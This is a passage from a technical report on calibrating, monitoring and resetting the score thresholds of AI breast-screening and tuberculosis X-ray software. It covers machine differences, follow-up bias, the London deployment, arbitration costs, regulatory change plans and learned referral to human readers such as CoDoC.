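Using the GE threshold on Philips machines would produce five times as many flags. Like the jump after Grampian's software upgrade, that increase would overwhelm arbitration and prompt someone to investigate. It would waste staff time and worry healthy women, but the software would flag more cancers in the meantime. A department that monitors the share of women flagged therefore needs an alarm for a fall as well as a rise.

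The same unnoticed failure also occurs without deliberate skewing. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that, in the Swiss programme that used three makes of machine, cancers found at screening had a median score of 28 on Philips machines, 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE. The reading software was licensed for all three, and the programme and its radiologists did not know about the difference at first. Philips images gave the worst results in Switzerland but the best in Sweden, where the reading software was different, so a hospital cannot use a correction from a study of another product.

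### Cancers from one source, healthy women from another

A hospital with too few cancer cases may collect them over many years or from several sites, then add healthy women from whichever archive is easiest to search. Differences between machines are then hard to tell apart from differences between women with and without cancer.

Suppose one machine raises every score by 0.1. If all the cancers in a sample come from that machine and all the healthy women from another, the gap between the two groups widens by 0.1. The AUROC is then higher than it would be on either machine alone, and a threshold set to find the required number of cancers in this sample is 0.1 too high for the second machine.

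When a threshold is set to detect a target number of cancers, it depends only on the cancers in the sample. The healthy women affect only the predicted number of false positives, which can also be badly wrong. For one product, the predicted rate was 226 false positives per 1,000 examinations when the sample combined cancers imaged on GE machines with healthy women imaged on Philips machines, but the same threshold produced 154 on the representative data.

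Mixing years has much the same effect, because the machines changed over time. In the sample that combined cancers from later years with healthy women from earlier years, 41% of the cancer examinations came from Philips machines, compared with 0.1% of the healthy women's. Schurz and colleagues think mismatched years distorted the results mainly because of such differences in make, model and software version.

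### The densest breasts

Fewer than 3% of the women screened in 2017 had density D. Leaving this group out did not significantly change the AUROC of any product, but the threshold set without it raised false positives by 27–35%. Schurz and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the distribution of scores. In principle, a small group can have this effect because a threshold, unlike AUROC, depends mainly on the scores close to it.

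The study's counts, however, suggest that the cause was the lower cancer rate in the sample without density D. The target was always 4.08 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations. After the reweighting, the representative data contained 7.5 cancers per 1,000, but the sample without density D contained only 7.0. To reach the target, the software had to find 58% of the cancers in that sample instead of 54%, which required a lower threshold. At that threshold, one product flagged 8.8% of healthy women without density D and 8.9% of all healthy women, so including the densest breasts barely changed the share flagged. AUROC did not reflect the difference in cancer rates because it does not depend on how common cancer is.

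The same difference in targets inflates the figures in every row of the first table except the last two, where the targets are the same. It also explains why the low-density and high-density samples both led to a lower threshold than the full sample. That would be impossible if all three thresholds had been set for the same sensitivity, because the full-sample threshold would have to lie between the other two.

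With equal sensitivity targets, thresholds set on the low-density sample would have reduced cancer detection by about 1–6%, and those set on the high-density sample would have raised it by about 1–8%. Using only invasive cancers would have changed detection by 1% or less. Combining cancers from the early period with healthy women from the late period would have reduced detection by 6–10%, although the effect of this sample looks small in the table.

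A target set in cancers per 1,000 women therefore works only if cancer is as common in the sample as in the clinic. A sensitivity target avoids that problem, but it depends even more on which cancers are counted.

### How long to wait for a cancer

To decide which women had cancer, researchers must choose how long to follow them after screening. Schurz and colleagues scored the same radiologists' decisions using four follow-up periods, at a specificity of 93%.

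| Follow-up | Radiologists' sensitivity | Implied number of cancers for every 100 that radiologists flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | 108 |
| 24 months | 73% | 137 |
| 36 months | 54% | 185 |
| 48 months | 33% | 303 |

The radiologists' results look worse with longer follow-up because it adds cancers that they did not flag, not because their reading got worse. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram, and others had not yet developed.

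With only 12 months of follow-up, most of the cancers counted are ones the radiologists found themselves. A woman they recalled had further tests, which could reveal a cancer at once. A woman whom only the software would have flagged had no further tests, so any cancer she had may have stayed hidden for years. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) explain in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* that this favours the original readers in retrospective studies. Taylor-Phillips, Seedat and colleagues (2022) write in *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* that this problem, known as differential verification or verification bias, affects most retrospective studies of this software.

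The bias also affects any threshold set to match the readers. Suppose radiologists flag 100 cancers. At some threshold, the software flags 80 of these and another 20 that the radiologists missed, which doctors diagnose two or three years later. With 36 months of follow-up, the software also gets credit for 100 cancers, and the threshold can stay where it is. With 12 months, it gets credit for only 80, and the other 20 flags count as false positives. Matching the readers then means lowering the threshold until the software also flags the 20 cancers that only they found, and it will flag many healthy women too. In VAI.B, no product could match the radiologists' 12-month performance without many more false positives.

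The Danish study by Kühl and colleagues contains a real example of this. They set a threshold for Lunit's software so that its sensitivity matched that of the first human readers, 63.5%, counting cancers found at screening or within the next two years. The readers had flagged somewhat more of the cancers found at screening than the software did, but only 7.0% of interval cancers, while the software flagged about three times that share. When the researchers also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later, the software had a higher sensitivity than the readers at the same threshold, 35.9% against 31.5%.

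Freeman and colleagues reviewed three large studies in which 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. Schurz and colleagues think this was probably because follow-up was short, as the studies counted only cancers found at screening or within 12 months of it.

They preferred 36 months because it was the shortest period at which the software and the radiologists performed about equally, but this shows that the comparison is fair only if the two really are equally good. The Danish figures support the direction of the bias but not the choice of 36 months. A prospective study largely avoids this problem if women flagged by either the software or the radiologists receive further tests.

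Many datasets lack the data needed for a long follow-up. Of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven linked women with normal screening results to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found at screening, which gives the readers the greatest advantage.

### What a threshold-setting sample must match

The sample should first match the machines in use by more than manufacturer. Two of the Swedish regions used GE equipment, yet the products' AUROC differed significantly between them, probably because the models and software versions differed. The UK audit by Mackenzie and colleagues found three contrast settings and three sharpening levels among GE machines alone. The mix of machines and years should also be the same for women with cancer as for healthy women.

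The women's ages also matter. A threshold set only on women aged 40–49 raised false positives by 130–232% when applied to the whole Swedish population. One set on women aged 50–69, close to the range that Britain invites, raised them by 26–37%, and most of that increase probably came from the difference in targets described above. The sample should also resemble the clinic's population in its mix of breast densities and cancer types, and should include cancers that appeared between screenings.

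A hospital can achieve this without collecting every examination. Radiologists had flagged 53.2 per 1,000 of the roughly 40,900 examinations in the full set of 2017 screenings. A sample of 5,201, with every cancer and five healthy women per cancer, gave an estimate of 53.9 per 1,000 after reweighting. With only one healthy woman per cancer, the estimate was 61.5.

Schurz and colleagues had to leave out screenings after April 2019 because three years of follow-up were not yet available. By the time a hospital knows which women had cancer, it may have upgraded or replaced the machines that took their mammograms, and the threshold needs to suit the current machines. The hospital could set the first threshold on older cases, then adjust it to the current machines with the score matching described for Grampian.

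The size of the errors in VAI.B is not a reliable forecast for another hospital. The researchers made the mismatches extreme, and an ordinary sample would seldom take all its cancers from one manufacturer and all its healthy women from another. They tested only two manufacturers and older versions of the three products, and the density categories came from Lunit's software, one of the products tested. The confidence intervals for false positives are also too narrow, because counting each healthy woman about 27 times adds no information.

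The simulation also treated the software's decision as final. If a radiologist still reads every mammogram, they would find some of the cancers that the software misses at a strict threshold, and arbitration would dismiss many of the extra false positives from a lenient one. Both numbers depend on how readers respond to the software, which cannot be determined from past mammograms.

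## Breast screening in London: resetting the threshold after two weeks

Simulations such as VAI.B can show how far a threshold goes wrong, but not how a working service would notice the error or how its readers would respond. London studies of Google's mammography software tested both. Kelly and colleagues ran the software silently on current mammograms, meaning that its output did not affect any woman's care. They saw within about two weeks that it flagged too many women, and changed its thresholds.

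The researchers had chosen a separate threshold for each screening service, using historical mammograms (about 10,000 per service in London) from women who appeared nowhere else in the study. They looked for the highest sensitivity within agreed clinical and operational limits and left the network unchanged. These thresholds worked well in the retrospective test on 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The software flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and its recall rate was one percentage point higher.

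Two of the five services then took part in the deployment, which covered 12 screening sites and 9,266 cases between November 2023 and February 2024.

| Service and threshold | Cases | Software's recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original | 1,358 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, reset | 1,862 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, original | 2,320 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
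| Service 2, reset | 3,726 | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

### The team's own rule

The researchers aimed for a new threshold that would keep the software's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times its level with two human readers.

Only service 1 met the recall target, and only narrowly. Chance could have moved the gap between the software's rate and the first reader's by more than a point in either direction. The service also passed partly because the first reader flagged more women in the second period. If that reader's rate had stayed at 3.8%, the same software rate of 6.7% would have left a gap of 2.9 points, above the two-point limit. Service 2 missed the target by more than three points, which is too much for chance to explain, and its threshold was still in place when the study ended.

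The arbitration condition was much easier for service 2 to meet. Service 2 arbitrates every case that either reader flags, which was 12.1% of women in the retrospective data, so its limit would be about 30%. Even if the software and the first reader had never flagged the same woman, they would have sent only 14.7% to arbitration. Service 1 arbitrates only disagreements. Its historical rate was 3.9%, which gives a limit of just under 10%. It would have met this limit if the software and the first reader both flagged at least 0.8% of women, which is plausible because 0.7% had a cancer that screening found. A limit stated as a multiple of current arbitration is therefore strict for a service that arbitrates little and places almost no constraint on one that arbitrates a lot.

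### Why the thresholds were wrong

The software ranked breasts as well in the live data as in the retrospective data, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both. The problem was the threshold, so moving it was a reasonable remedy.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the change to the eight-year gap between the data used to set the thresholds and the deployment. In that time, services introduced new mammography machines, human readers became more specific (especially at service 2), and the mix of cases changed.

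The mammography machines are the most convincing explanation for the high recall rate. In the retrospective data, the software flagged 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, the model that Grampian used, compared with 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. If the London services had mostly moved to the newer model by 2023, that alone would bring the expected recall rate close to the 11.3% and 12.3% they saw. Only about 35 of the 4,692 women would have had cancers found at screening, too few to measure sensitivity well, but the group was already more than large enough to show that the recall rate was too high.

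The other two causes explain less. Higher specificity among the human readers widens the gap between their recall rate and the software's, but it cannot raise the software's own rate. Cancer was more common after the reset, but only 0.79% of all cases had a cancer found at screening, so even a doubling in cancers would have added less than one percentage point to the recall rate.

### What a recall rate can show

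The researchers used the recall rate because it was the only useful figure they had after two weeks. They could calculate it without follow-up. Half of the software's results were ready within 18 minutes of the scan, and half of the first readers' within about two days. Their retrospective study had needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that screening missed. In the deployment they followed women for three months, long enough to confirm most cancers that the readers had found.

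Two weeks of data were enough for a gap of seven points but would not be enough for a small one. Service 2 screened roughly 700 eligible women a week, so a true recall rate of 10% could appear as about 8% to 12% in a single week, a range wider than the two-point tolerance.

A recall rate also gives almost no information about missed cancers. Suppose that 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software flags 7 of them along with 93 healthy women. Its recall rate is 10%. If it then misses three more cancers and flags the same healthy women, the rate falls to 9.7%, too small a change to notice among the weekly fluctuations.

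The rate also cannot distinguish a technical fault from a real change in disease. If cancer became more common, the software should flag more women, and a service that raised the threshold to bring the rate back down would miss some of the additional cancers.

The comparison with a human reader has a further weakness, because readers and software respond differently to women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for comparison. In the retrospective test, the first reader flagged 11.8% of these women and the software flagged 7.1%. The published totals imply that the software flagged more of the returning women than the reader did, about 6.4% compared with 4.5%. First-time attenders made up 14% of that population. If their share rose to 30%, the overall gap between software and reader would shrink from one percentage point to roughly zero, even if neither had changed.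 A service should therefore compare the two groups of women separately before it resets the threshold.

### Too few cancers in a week

Cancer counts would resolve the question, unlike the recall rate, but they accumulate slowly. In the deployment, service 1 found 23 cancers over eight to ten weeks, or two or three a week, and service 2 found 50, or five or six a week.

In the retrospective data, the software flagged 91% of the cancers that screening found. Suppose its true sensitivity for such cancers is 90% and a service finds six of them in a week. The software would miss two or more in 11% of such weeks, so an alarm set at two misses would go off falsely about six times a year. An alarm set at three would go off falsely less than once a year, but if sensitivity fell to 80%, the three-miss alarm would go off in only one week in ten.

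Combining data from several weeks makes a fall easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a service needs about 70 cancers. That takes about three months of screening at service 2 and about half a year at service 1. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 cancers, or most of a year at service 2 and up to two years at service 1.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in any one group of women requires 150–200 cancers found at screening. They estimate that this would take 10,000–15,000 examinations, but at the rate at which cancers were found in their own deployment, it would take 19,000–25,000.

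Monitoring would be even harder once the software went live. In the silent deployment, two people read every mammogram, so the service could see when the software missed a cancer that either of them found. Once the software replaces the second reader, the service can detect a miss at screening only if the first reader finds the cancer.

### Estimating errors without outcomes

Several research groups have tried to estimate sensitivity from the software's scores alone. The simplest method treats each score as a probability. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 women, with an average predicted probability of cancer of 7%, and clears the other 9,000, with an average of 0.1%. The estimate is 70 cancers flagged and 9 missed, a sensitivity of 89%. If the true average among the cleared women is 0.2%, the software has missed 18 cancers and its sensitivity is 80%. An error of a tenth of a percentage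 point in the cleared women's average is enough to hide the fall in sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues say that Google's scores are not perfectly calibrated as probabilities.

Flühmann and colleagues developed a method that does not assume the probabilities are accurate. Using labelled images, they find a confidence level such that the share of flagged images above it equals the share of flags that were correct. They do the same for cleared images, then apply both levels to new, unlabelled data. From the two resulting shares, they estimate sensitivity, specificity and the other usual measures.

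They tested this and several other methods on chest X-rays. Estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection, and by about 5 on images from other hospitals. The researchers also added white bars to X-rays to teach the network to associate the bars with disease, then tested it on images where the bars were misleading. The estimates fell, but by less than real performance did. When disease frequency changed, all the methods performed poorly. The new method's estimates of sensitivity changed although the real sensitivity stayed constant.

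*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, MOVAL, which adjusts confidence separately for each class and averages several measures of it. Across the paper's classification tests, MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy and 15.8 points for sensitivity. The best earlier method was off by 19.4 points for sensitivity. An error of 15.8 points would be large enough to hide the ten-point fall in the example above.

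Its developers say that no such method can be guaranteed to work under every kind of shift, and they recommend using a small labelled sample when the shift is severe. This is good advice for a common disease, but in breast screening a random sample of 1,000 women contains about eight cancers, so a small sample would give a very imprecise estimate of sensitivity.

### Identifying the type of shift

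Another approach is to find out what has changed and choose the remedy accordingly. Roschewitz and colleagues' method first compares new images with a labelled reference set, using both the software's scores and a general description of each image from a separate network. If the two sets differ, the method estimates how common the disease is in the new images and resamples the reference set to match. If the image descriptions then agree, a change in disease frequency explains the shift. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of scores shows whether disease frequency has changed as well.

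With 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations), the method correctly identified a change in disease frequency 91% of the time and a change in the images 87% of the time. When the share of women and the frequency of disease changed together, it was right 75% of the time.

Those tests were much easier than breast screening would be. The chest X-ray experiments raised the frequency of pneumonia from 4% to at least 15%. The mammography experiments looked at four categories of breast density instead of cancer. Among 500 screened women, a 50% rise in cancer means about six cases instead of four, a difference that no method could reliably distinguish from chance.

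The method looks more useful for detecting changes in the images. In London it might have shown within days that the mammograms no longer resembled those from 2016. The machine model recorded in each image header would have revealed the change with no extra analysis. Neither check can establish that a change does harm. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review of methods for detecting and correcting such problems, notes more generally that many shifts do not significantly reduce performance and that most research stops at detecting them.

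### The price of an arbitration

The threshold also determines how much of the second reader's time the software really saves. In the retrospective simulation, a 60% rise in arbitration reads turned a saving of 46% in ordinary reads into one of 32% in total reader time. The published totals count each arbitration read as five ordinary ones:

two human readers: 249,916 + 5 × 7,740 = 288,616

one reader and the software: 133,943 + 5 × 12,408 = 195,983

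The factor of five comes from earlier British timings by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson, in which an arbitration read took 132 seconds and an ordinary read took 25. The saving would fall to 21% if an arbitration took as long as ten ordinary reads, and would disappear if it took as long as about 25 ordinary reads.

The same factor gives an estimate of the extra work the original London thresholds would have created in live use. At service 1, the software's recall rate was 4.6 percentage points higher before the reset than after it. If nearly all of those extra flags led to arbitration, they would have added the equivalent of 23 ordinary reads per 100 women. Removing the second reader saves 100 reads per 100 women, so the original threshold would have cancelled almost a quarter of the saving.

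### What arbitrators did with the software's flags

The simulation could not show what people would decide at arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from the same two London services. They compared the original pair of readers with the first reader paired with the software. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each service's normal rules. The final analysis covered 45,602 women.

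| Service | Cases it arbitrates | Arbitrations, two readers | Arbitrations, reader and software | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagreements only | 891 | 2,158 | 142% |
| 2 | Every case that either reader flags | 2,558 | 3,125 | 22% |

Service 1's arbitrations rose to 2.4 times their former level, just within the limit the London team had set. Service 2's rose by only a fifth, because it had already been arbitrating cases on which both readers agreed.

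Warren and colleagues report a 40% saving in reading time and say they counted each arbitration as five reads. Calculated that way from their counts, the saving is 34%. It falls to 31%, close to the figure from the larger study, when the calculation includes the 4,354 women whose mammograms the software could not process, who would still need two readers.

After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally. Sensitivity, counting all cancers that appeared within 39 months, was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% without it, and the final recall rates were 3.9% and 4.2%. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of the cancers found at the next screening round, but arbitration left only about 8–9% of each group flagged.

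The arbitrators overruled 93 correct flags from the software, 80 of them for cancers that were found only after that screening round. They often had good reason to. Among the 84 women for whom the researchers knew the cancer's position, the software had marked the wrong place in 36 and had marked other areas as well as the cancer in another 20. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which only the arbitrators could use for comparison. The arbitrators also had to find a few cancers among many false alarms, since 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned women without cancer.

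The detection results weaken the case for a sensitive threshold. In the larger study, replacing the second reader with AI appeared to raise cancer detection by 17.7%, but that simulation counted cancers that reached arbitration or further assessment, without knowing what arbitrators would decide. With real arbitrators, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that chance could explain. A lower threshold is therefore certain to add arbitration work but may not find more cancers, at least with readers new to the software. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" it.

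Warren and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to reduce arbitration. They also suggest reducing false marks, using earlier mammograms and training readers better. If these changes led arbitrators to accept more of the correct flags, a sensitive threshold could become worthwhile again. The number of extra arbitrations justified to find one more cancer depends on cost, which the next section covers.

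### When a new threshold makes a new device

Regulators may treat software with a reset threshold as a modified medical device, even though only one number has changed. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before introducing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Moving a threshold trades false alarms against missed cancers, so a change as large as London's would probably count as such a change.

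American law lets manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the December 2024 version, a plan describes each intended change, sets out how the manufacturer will test and introduce it, and assesses the benefits and risks. The tests need acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan can make the changes without a new submission, but changing the plan itself generally requires one.

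A plan can allow different changes at different sites if it states which local conditions justify them. It can also cover automatic changes, and FDA suggests that manufacturers define the permitted range for these. These provisions would suit a threshold that depends on the mammography machine.

Two of the guidance's six worked examples are close to a threshold change, though none concerns a threshold alone. In one, software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays may be used with new X-ray machines once tests show equivalent performance. In the other, a manufacturer's plan covers retraining ventilator software for particular sites, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan and therefore needs a new submission.

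The ventilator example is relevant to a reset like London's. If a plan required the manufacturer to confirm sensitivity on a set number of cancers, the manufacturer could not finish the reset in two weeks, and using the recall rate instead would depart from the plan. A workable plan might allow a provisional change based on recall rates, within a stated range, and require a check against cancers some months later.

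Vara says the thresholds of its certified mammography software can differ between sites, so European certification evidently leaves some room for local adjustment. In Britain, Kelly and colleagues call for new regulatory frameworks that include predetermined change control plans. The NHS screening programme also requires two human readers, so national guidelines would have to change before software could replace one of them, whatever the threshold.

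## Learned referral in breast and tuberculosis screening: the cost of the reviewer

The London team limited recalls and arbitrations directly. A service can instead assign a cost to each reading and each wrong decision, then work out which images are worth referring. Chi-Keung Chow published the basic rule for pattern-recognition systems in general in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

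### Chow's rule

Let C be the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review, and p the probability that the software is wrong about an image. Letting the software's decision stand costs pC on average. A review by a reader who never makes mistakes costs c. The service should therefore refer the image if pC > c, or

p > c / C

If an error is as bad as 50 readings, the cut-off for referral is an error probability of 2%. Among 100 images with an error probability of 3%, the software would make three errors on average, which is as bad as 150 readings, while reviewing all the images takes 100.

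Readers make mistakes too. If the reader would be wrong on a share q of such images, a review costs c + qC, and the rule becomes

p − q > c / C

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that, for any two decision-makers, a case should go to the second if the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of asking. If preventing one error is worth 50 readings, a reader who errs on 3% of such images raises the referral cut-off from a 2% to a 5% probability of software error. At 4%, the reader is still slightly more accurate than the software, but it would take 100 readings to prevent one error.

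The value of q has to be estimated from images similar to the one being considered for referral. A reader who errs on 3% of all images may err on 10% of those the software scores as uncertain, in which case the cut-off for the uncertain images is 12%.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong. A cut-off of 2% leaves little room for such errors, and on TN3K the thyroid software's probabilities were off by an average of 19 percentage points.

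### Why unequal costs require two cut-offs

Missing a disease usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. Suppose a missed case is as bad as 500 readings by a reviewer and a false alarm is as bad as 10, and let d be the probability that the patient has the disease. Measured in readings, the expected loss is 500d for reporting the image as normal, 10(1 − d) for flagging it, and 1 for referring it to a reviewer who makes no mistakes. The software should therefore report the image as normal if d is below 0.2%, flag it if d is above 90%, and refer it otherwise.

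A single uncertainty threshold cannot account for some mistakes being worse than others. Entropy, for example, gives the same uncertainty for a 5% and a 95% probability of disease, although a mistake counts 50 times as much in one case as in the other.

A fallible reader changes both cut-offs. The table compares a perfect reader with one who has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on referred images.

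| Reader | Report as normal below | Flag without review above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.2% | 90% |
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 0.33% | 14% |

The upper cut-off falls so far because the fallible reader would dismiss one in ten patients with the disease. Above 14%, those dismissals outweigh the false alarms the reader would prevent. The calculation assumes that the reader is equally accurate at every score, which is probably too pessimistic for images with obvious disease. Still, the London arbitrations showed that wrongful dismissals are a practical concern.

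### How CoDoC learns what to refer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a Google system that learns the two cut-offs from past cases. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

CoDoC needs three inputs for each past case: the reading software's score, the clinician's opinion, and the outcome, such as a biopsy result. It doesn't use the images or change the reading software, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product. A few hundred cases are typically enough to train it, according to Dvijotham and Cemgil's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023).

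The system looks for the range of scores in which referral most improves

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on finding disease. When the software's own answer is "no disease", referral changes the result only if the clinician flags the patient. CoDoC therefore estimates how many diseased and how many healthy patients with that score clinicians would flag. When the software's answer is "disease", it compares the patients whom clinicians would clear.

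For example, suppose λ is 0.5, and a narrow range of scores just below the software's disease threshold contains 4% of diseased patients and 1% of healthy ones. Clinicians flag 70% of these diseased patients and 20% of these healthy ones. Referral would raise sensitivity by 2.8 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.2, so CoDoC refers these cases. A range of much lower scores might contain 0.5% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones, with clinicians flagging 60% of these diseased patients and 5% of these healthy ones. Referral there would raise sensitivity by 0.3 points and lower specificity by 1.5, so CoDoC keeps the software's negative result.

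With few diseased cases, many cut-offs fit the past data equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimated distributions of scores, which gives a single choice of cut-offs. In large samples, smoothing performed almost the same as a direct search for the best cut-offs, but it did better in an American dataset with only 26 cancers for training.

The formula contains no cost for a clinician's reading, so CoDoC refers a case whenever the clinician is expected to do even slightly better. Its developers say that a hospital can add a penalty for referrals.

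### The British and tuberculosis results

The British test used past mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The table shows the versions of CoDoC tuned for high specificity.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, referral to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
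| CoDoC, referral to the first reader only | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC with referral to double reading produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, without missing more cancers and with 66% fewer human reads. The specificities in the preprint imply a smaller reduction in false positives of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

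They also write that referral to a single reader beat double reading with only 15% of that reader's workload. The figures don't support this, because sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 13 fewer cancers detected out of 414. The study's statistical tests treated a shortfall of up to five points as acceptable.

For tuberculosis, the researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The X-ray is used to decide who needs Xpert, a genetic test of sputum that also served as the reference standard. Five commercial products scored the X-rays, and CoDoC improved three of them. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

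| Product | Specificity alone | Specificity with CoDoC | Radiologist reads per 100 X-rays | Reads per unnecessary test avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 68.3% | 34 | at least 13 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 27 | at least 16 |
| 3 | 62.7% | 67.7% | 26 | at least 5 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, so whether referral was worthwhile depends on the price of an Xpert test. If a test costs as much as ten readings, referring cases to a radiologist is worthwhile only for product 3.

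Referral did not help the other two products, which were the most accurate. To test whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and train on the test data itself. Even with these advantages, it gained almost nothing, so no rule based only on the score could have helped much. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying for any referrals.

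### CoDoC at other sites

The researchers also tested the British mammography software at an American screening centre whose images it had never processed. A single radiologist had read each case there.

| American centre | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Software alone | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| CoDoC, aimed at specificity | 50.0% | 91.2% |
| CoDoC, aimed at sensitivity | 56.9% | 87.5% |

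At the new site, CoDoC referred roughly half of the cases, compared with 15–34% when it referred to a single reader in Britain. It maintained its performance partly because people read a larger share of the cases.

The researchers retrained CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, and did not test an old threshold on the new data. The result therefore supports resetting a referral rule rather than carrying it over. They report that even 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. At that centre's cancer rate, however, 40 randomly chosen cases would contain no cancer about half the time, so a hospital would have to select cases with known cancers.

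At another American centre, with another developer's software, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% and halved their reading workload. Its sensitivity equalled the radiologists' 96.7%, but the published figures imply that there were only 30 cancers, of which 29 were detected. Follow-up lasted just 120 days, which favours the original readers for the reasons given in the section on Sweden.

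In the British data, CoDoC also had higher sensitivity, higher specificity or both than every reader whose opinions it had not been trained on. Without any information about age, CoDoC referred women over 70 more often, for whom the software had much lower specificity than the readers.

All these results come from past cases. In 2023, Dvijotham and Cemgil called the research "purely theoretical" and wrote that they were working with external partners to evaluate it. The later studies of learned referral covered below are benchmark comparisons and simulations, not trials of CoDoC with patients. Google's 2026 London studies tested a different arrangement.

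### Learned referral compared with uncertainty thresholds

CoDoC does not change the diagnostic network, but many other methods train a network to choose between a diagnosis and referral by adding "refer" as an extra answer and penalizing its use. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two such methods with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They measured balanced accuracy on the photographs left to the software.

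On familiar photographs, both learned methods improved at first as they referred more, but one got worse beyond a referral rate of about 15% and the other beyond about 40%. Balanced accuracy rose steadily as more photographs were referred using three of the uncertainty scores, including the simple softmax probability. It fell with Monte Carlo dropout, although that method had done best on American photographs in the retinal benchmark by Band and colleagues.

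The learned method in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) had learned to refer mostly photographs of diseased eyes, whether or not the software would have classified them correctly. It had done well on chest X-rays. For fluid around the lung, it had matched the results of an older learned method while referring 36% of patients instead of 69%. Liu and colleagues had balanced the numbers of diseased and healthy patients, so the rarity of glaucoma may explain the difference.

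To simulate a shift, Wundram and Baumgartner added blur or random noise to the photographs. Blur did little harm. With noise, only two uncertainty scores still behaved as expected, and the method with the shortcut got worse at every referral rate. Every network classified photographs from an unfamiliar camera so poorly that the researchers did not test referral on them.

Small changes in the cost weight caused large changes in the referral rate. With noisy or blurred photographs, lowering this weight sometimes even reduced referrals. In a related task, finding heart attacks in hospital discharge summaries, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight by 6%, from 1.31 to 1.23, and the referral rate rose from 38% to 56%. A manager who lowered this weight slightly to reflect a change in salaries could increase the readers' workload by about half.

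Uncertainty thresholds were sometimes hard to set too, because many photographs had scores close to zero and a slightly lower threshold could refer every image. But a department can try another threshold on existing scores within seconds, while these learned methods require training a new network for each reviewer cost.

This comparison doesn't settle which approach is better, because it covers only one dataset and two learned methods and leaves out the accuracy of human readers, which learned referral is mainly meant to account for. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, found more favourable results for a learned method in software that outlines structures in images. They kept the main network fixed and trained a small add-on to predict its errors. With a 20% review budget, the add-on caught more errors than the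 original uncertainty score in 16 of 18 comparisons.

The add-on lost its advantage when Maganti and Gowda applied it to another dataset without retraining. It did significantly better than plain uncertainty in eight comparisons and significantly worse in seven. They recommend retraining it on local images where possible, so a department without labelled local cases has little reason to prefer learned referral.

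### How accurate readers are on referred cases

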